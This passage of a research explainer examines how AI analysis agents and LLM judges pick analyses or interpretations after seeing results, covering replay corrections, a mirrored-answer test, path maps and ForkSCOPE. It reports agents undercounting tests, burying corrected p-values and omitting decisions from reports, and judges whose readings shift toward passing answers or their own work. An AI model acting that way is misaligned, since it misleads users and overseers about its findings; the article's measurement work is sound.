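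In a reanalysis of a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70 to correct for them. When replayed on subsamples of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests, and at least a quarter of the analyses it chose were not among the original 26. It chose 129 distinct analyses across the replays, and a simple correction for just 38 tests would raise the p-value to 1. The agent's original list was therefore too short to give a valid guarantee, although correcting for it was enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Replaying the agent instead gave a corrected p-value of 0.053.

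The corrections also rarely reached the reader. In the simulated trials, agents never returned the corrected p-value as their main finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave it in their opening.

### From p-values to grades

A grade has no equivalent of the 5% guarantee, because nobody knows in advance how often an answer should pass. The formula for corrected p-values therefore doesn't carry over, but the comparison behind it does. Let $\rho_r$ be how often a judge uses reading $r$, and $p_r$ the share of answers that pass under it. Let $\lambda_r$ be how many times more often than usual the judge uses that reading on answers that pass under it. Then

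$$\text{reported success} = \sum_r \rho_r\,\lambda_r\,p_r.$$

If every $\lambda_r$ is 1, the judge's choice of reading doesn't depend on whether the answer passes. The grader who was generous a quarter of the time had five independent readings, each of which passed 20% of answers. Every $\lambda_r$ for that grader is about 1.59, which again gives a reported rate of $0.2 \times 1.59$, or about 32%. Like the bounds on selection, $\lambda$ doesn't detect a judge that is lenient regardless of the results.

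How to measure $\lambda$ depends on whether the judge chooses one reading for a whole benchmark or a reading for each answer. If it chooses one for the whole benchmark, an evaluator can follow the replay method closely by giving fresh copies of the judge random subsets of the graded tasks and checking whether they pick a reading more often on subsets where that reading gives a high score. If it chooses a reading for each answer, there is nothing to subsample, so the evaluator has to change the answer.

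### A proposed test: does the reading follow the answer?

One proposed test would keep the task fixed, vary the answer, and record the judge's stated reading for each answer. Choi and colleagues used similar logic when they reversed the payoffs of an ambiguous rule.

Take the request to make a program faster, and prepare two edits that mirror each other.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean running time | down 12% | up 8% |
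| Longest running time | up 8% | down 12% |
| Passes if "faster" refers to | the mean | the longest time |

Fresh copies of the judge grade each edit 50 times. Each copy sees only one edit, and must give a verdict and state what it takes "faster" to mean. If the judge's reading doesn't depend on the answer, it will name the mean about equally often for both edits. Each reading passes exactly one edit, so the judge's pass rate averaged over the two edits will then be about 50%, however often it uses each reading.

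Suppose the judge names the mean 40 times out of 50 for edit A and 25 times out of 50 for edit B. It then passes A 80% of the time and B 50% of the time, for an average of 65%. The 15 points above 50% come from a reading that changes with the answer. The 30-point difference in how often the judge names the mean is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Several things could mislead the evaluator:

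- A judge might always take "faster" to mean that either figure improves. It would pass both edits without ever changing its reading, so verdicts alone can't settle the matter.
- The stated reading may not be the one the judge used. The evaluator can apply the stated reading to the timings and check that it gives the same verdict.
- Being asked for a reading may make the judge more careful than it is in ordinary use. A second batch of gradings without the question would show whether the pass rates differ.
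- Seeing an answer can teach a grader something about the task, as it did for the people who relaxed their proper-noun rule. Mirrored answers help here, because neither edit contains more information than the other.

The same design could test self-preference. If the judge's reading changes more when the edit is labelled as the judge's own work, that would be direct evidence that it interprets the criteria in its own favour.

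### Showing people the paths not taken

Another approach is to show the user what the agent assumed. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and quotes the residents' price. The price matches the website, so checking the agent's work doesn't reveal the problem. A path map would show the teacher the non-residents' price as well.

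Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested displays of alternative analyses on 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. Each person saw a single analysis of one question, and three or nine alternative analyses of another. The single analysis was always the most extreme of the nine in one direction, so this was a demanding case. When participants saw alternatives, they gave the extreme result about 0.28 less weight on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). They also took over two minutes longer and reported more mental effort. Nine alternatives helped only slightly more than three, if at all.

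When the researchers asked the 48 participants what they would try next, only six suggested a specific alternative, so people can't be relied on to think of the missing analyses themselves. But displaying the results of different analyses also lets readers choose an analysis after seeing its result. One participant dealt with the conflicting analyses by picking the one closest to their own beliefs.

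ForkSCOPE, the tool by Balaji and colleagues, guards against this by hiding which option would push a result up or down. Language models extract each decision from an agent's code and match it to the written report. Two options count as true alternatives, and belong to the same fork, if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script.

The researchers applied the tool to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses of the football data and 19 human analyses of the same question. The tool found 317 forks, 17 of them both common and contested. One fork was the verdict rule, which the analysts chose themselves. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, though this figure roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model did the reading. Common forks were stable between runs of the tool, but rarely used ones varied. Nobody has yet tested whether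 the tool helps people review an agent's work.

### What the methods cost

The published costs are hard to compare directly, because some are in dollars and others are counts of model runs.

| Method | Cost in the published example | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Grade under several set-ups | 17,000 judge calls for 17 runs of a 500-prompt benchmark | Verdicts that depend on the set-up or on noise |
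| m-value | About $100 per question, at $1.68 per agent run | A reported result that is unusual among plausible analyses |
| Replay correction | 240 to 640 agent runs per finding in simulations, and up to 3,000 on real data | An analysis chosen because of its result |
| Mirrored answers (proposal) | 100 judge calls per pair in the example above, plus writing the answers | A reading that changes with the answer |
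| Path map | Over two extra minutes of the reader's time; computing cost not measured | Assumptions the user would reject |
| ForkSCOPE | $804 for 223 analyses, or about $3.60 each | Decisions missing from the report, and common forks |

One collection of analyses can be reused for every later m-value on the same question, whereas the replay correction must be rerun for each new finding. At $1.68 per run, 240 replays would cost about $400 and 640 would cost about $1,075. These are rough estimates because the two studies used different models and tasks.

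Grading under several readings can cost almost nothing when the measurements already exist, as they do for the faster program, so it is a sensible first step. Replays can be reserved for cases where the readings disagree and the result matters. The prices don't include the time people need to decide which readings are acceptable. If the user is available, asking them whether the slowest input may get slower costs less than any of these methods and is the only way to learn which reading they intended. Asking works best before the user has seen the timings.
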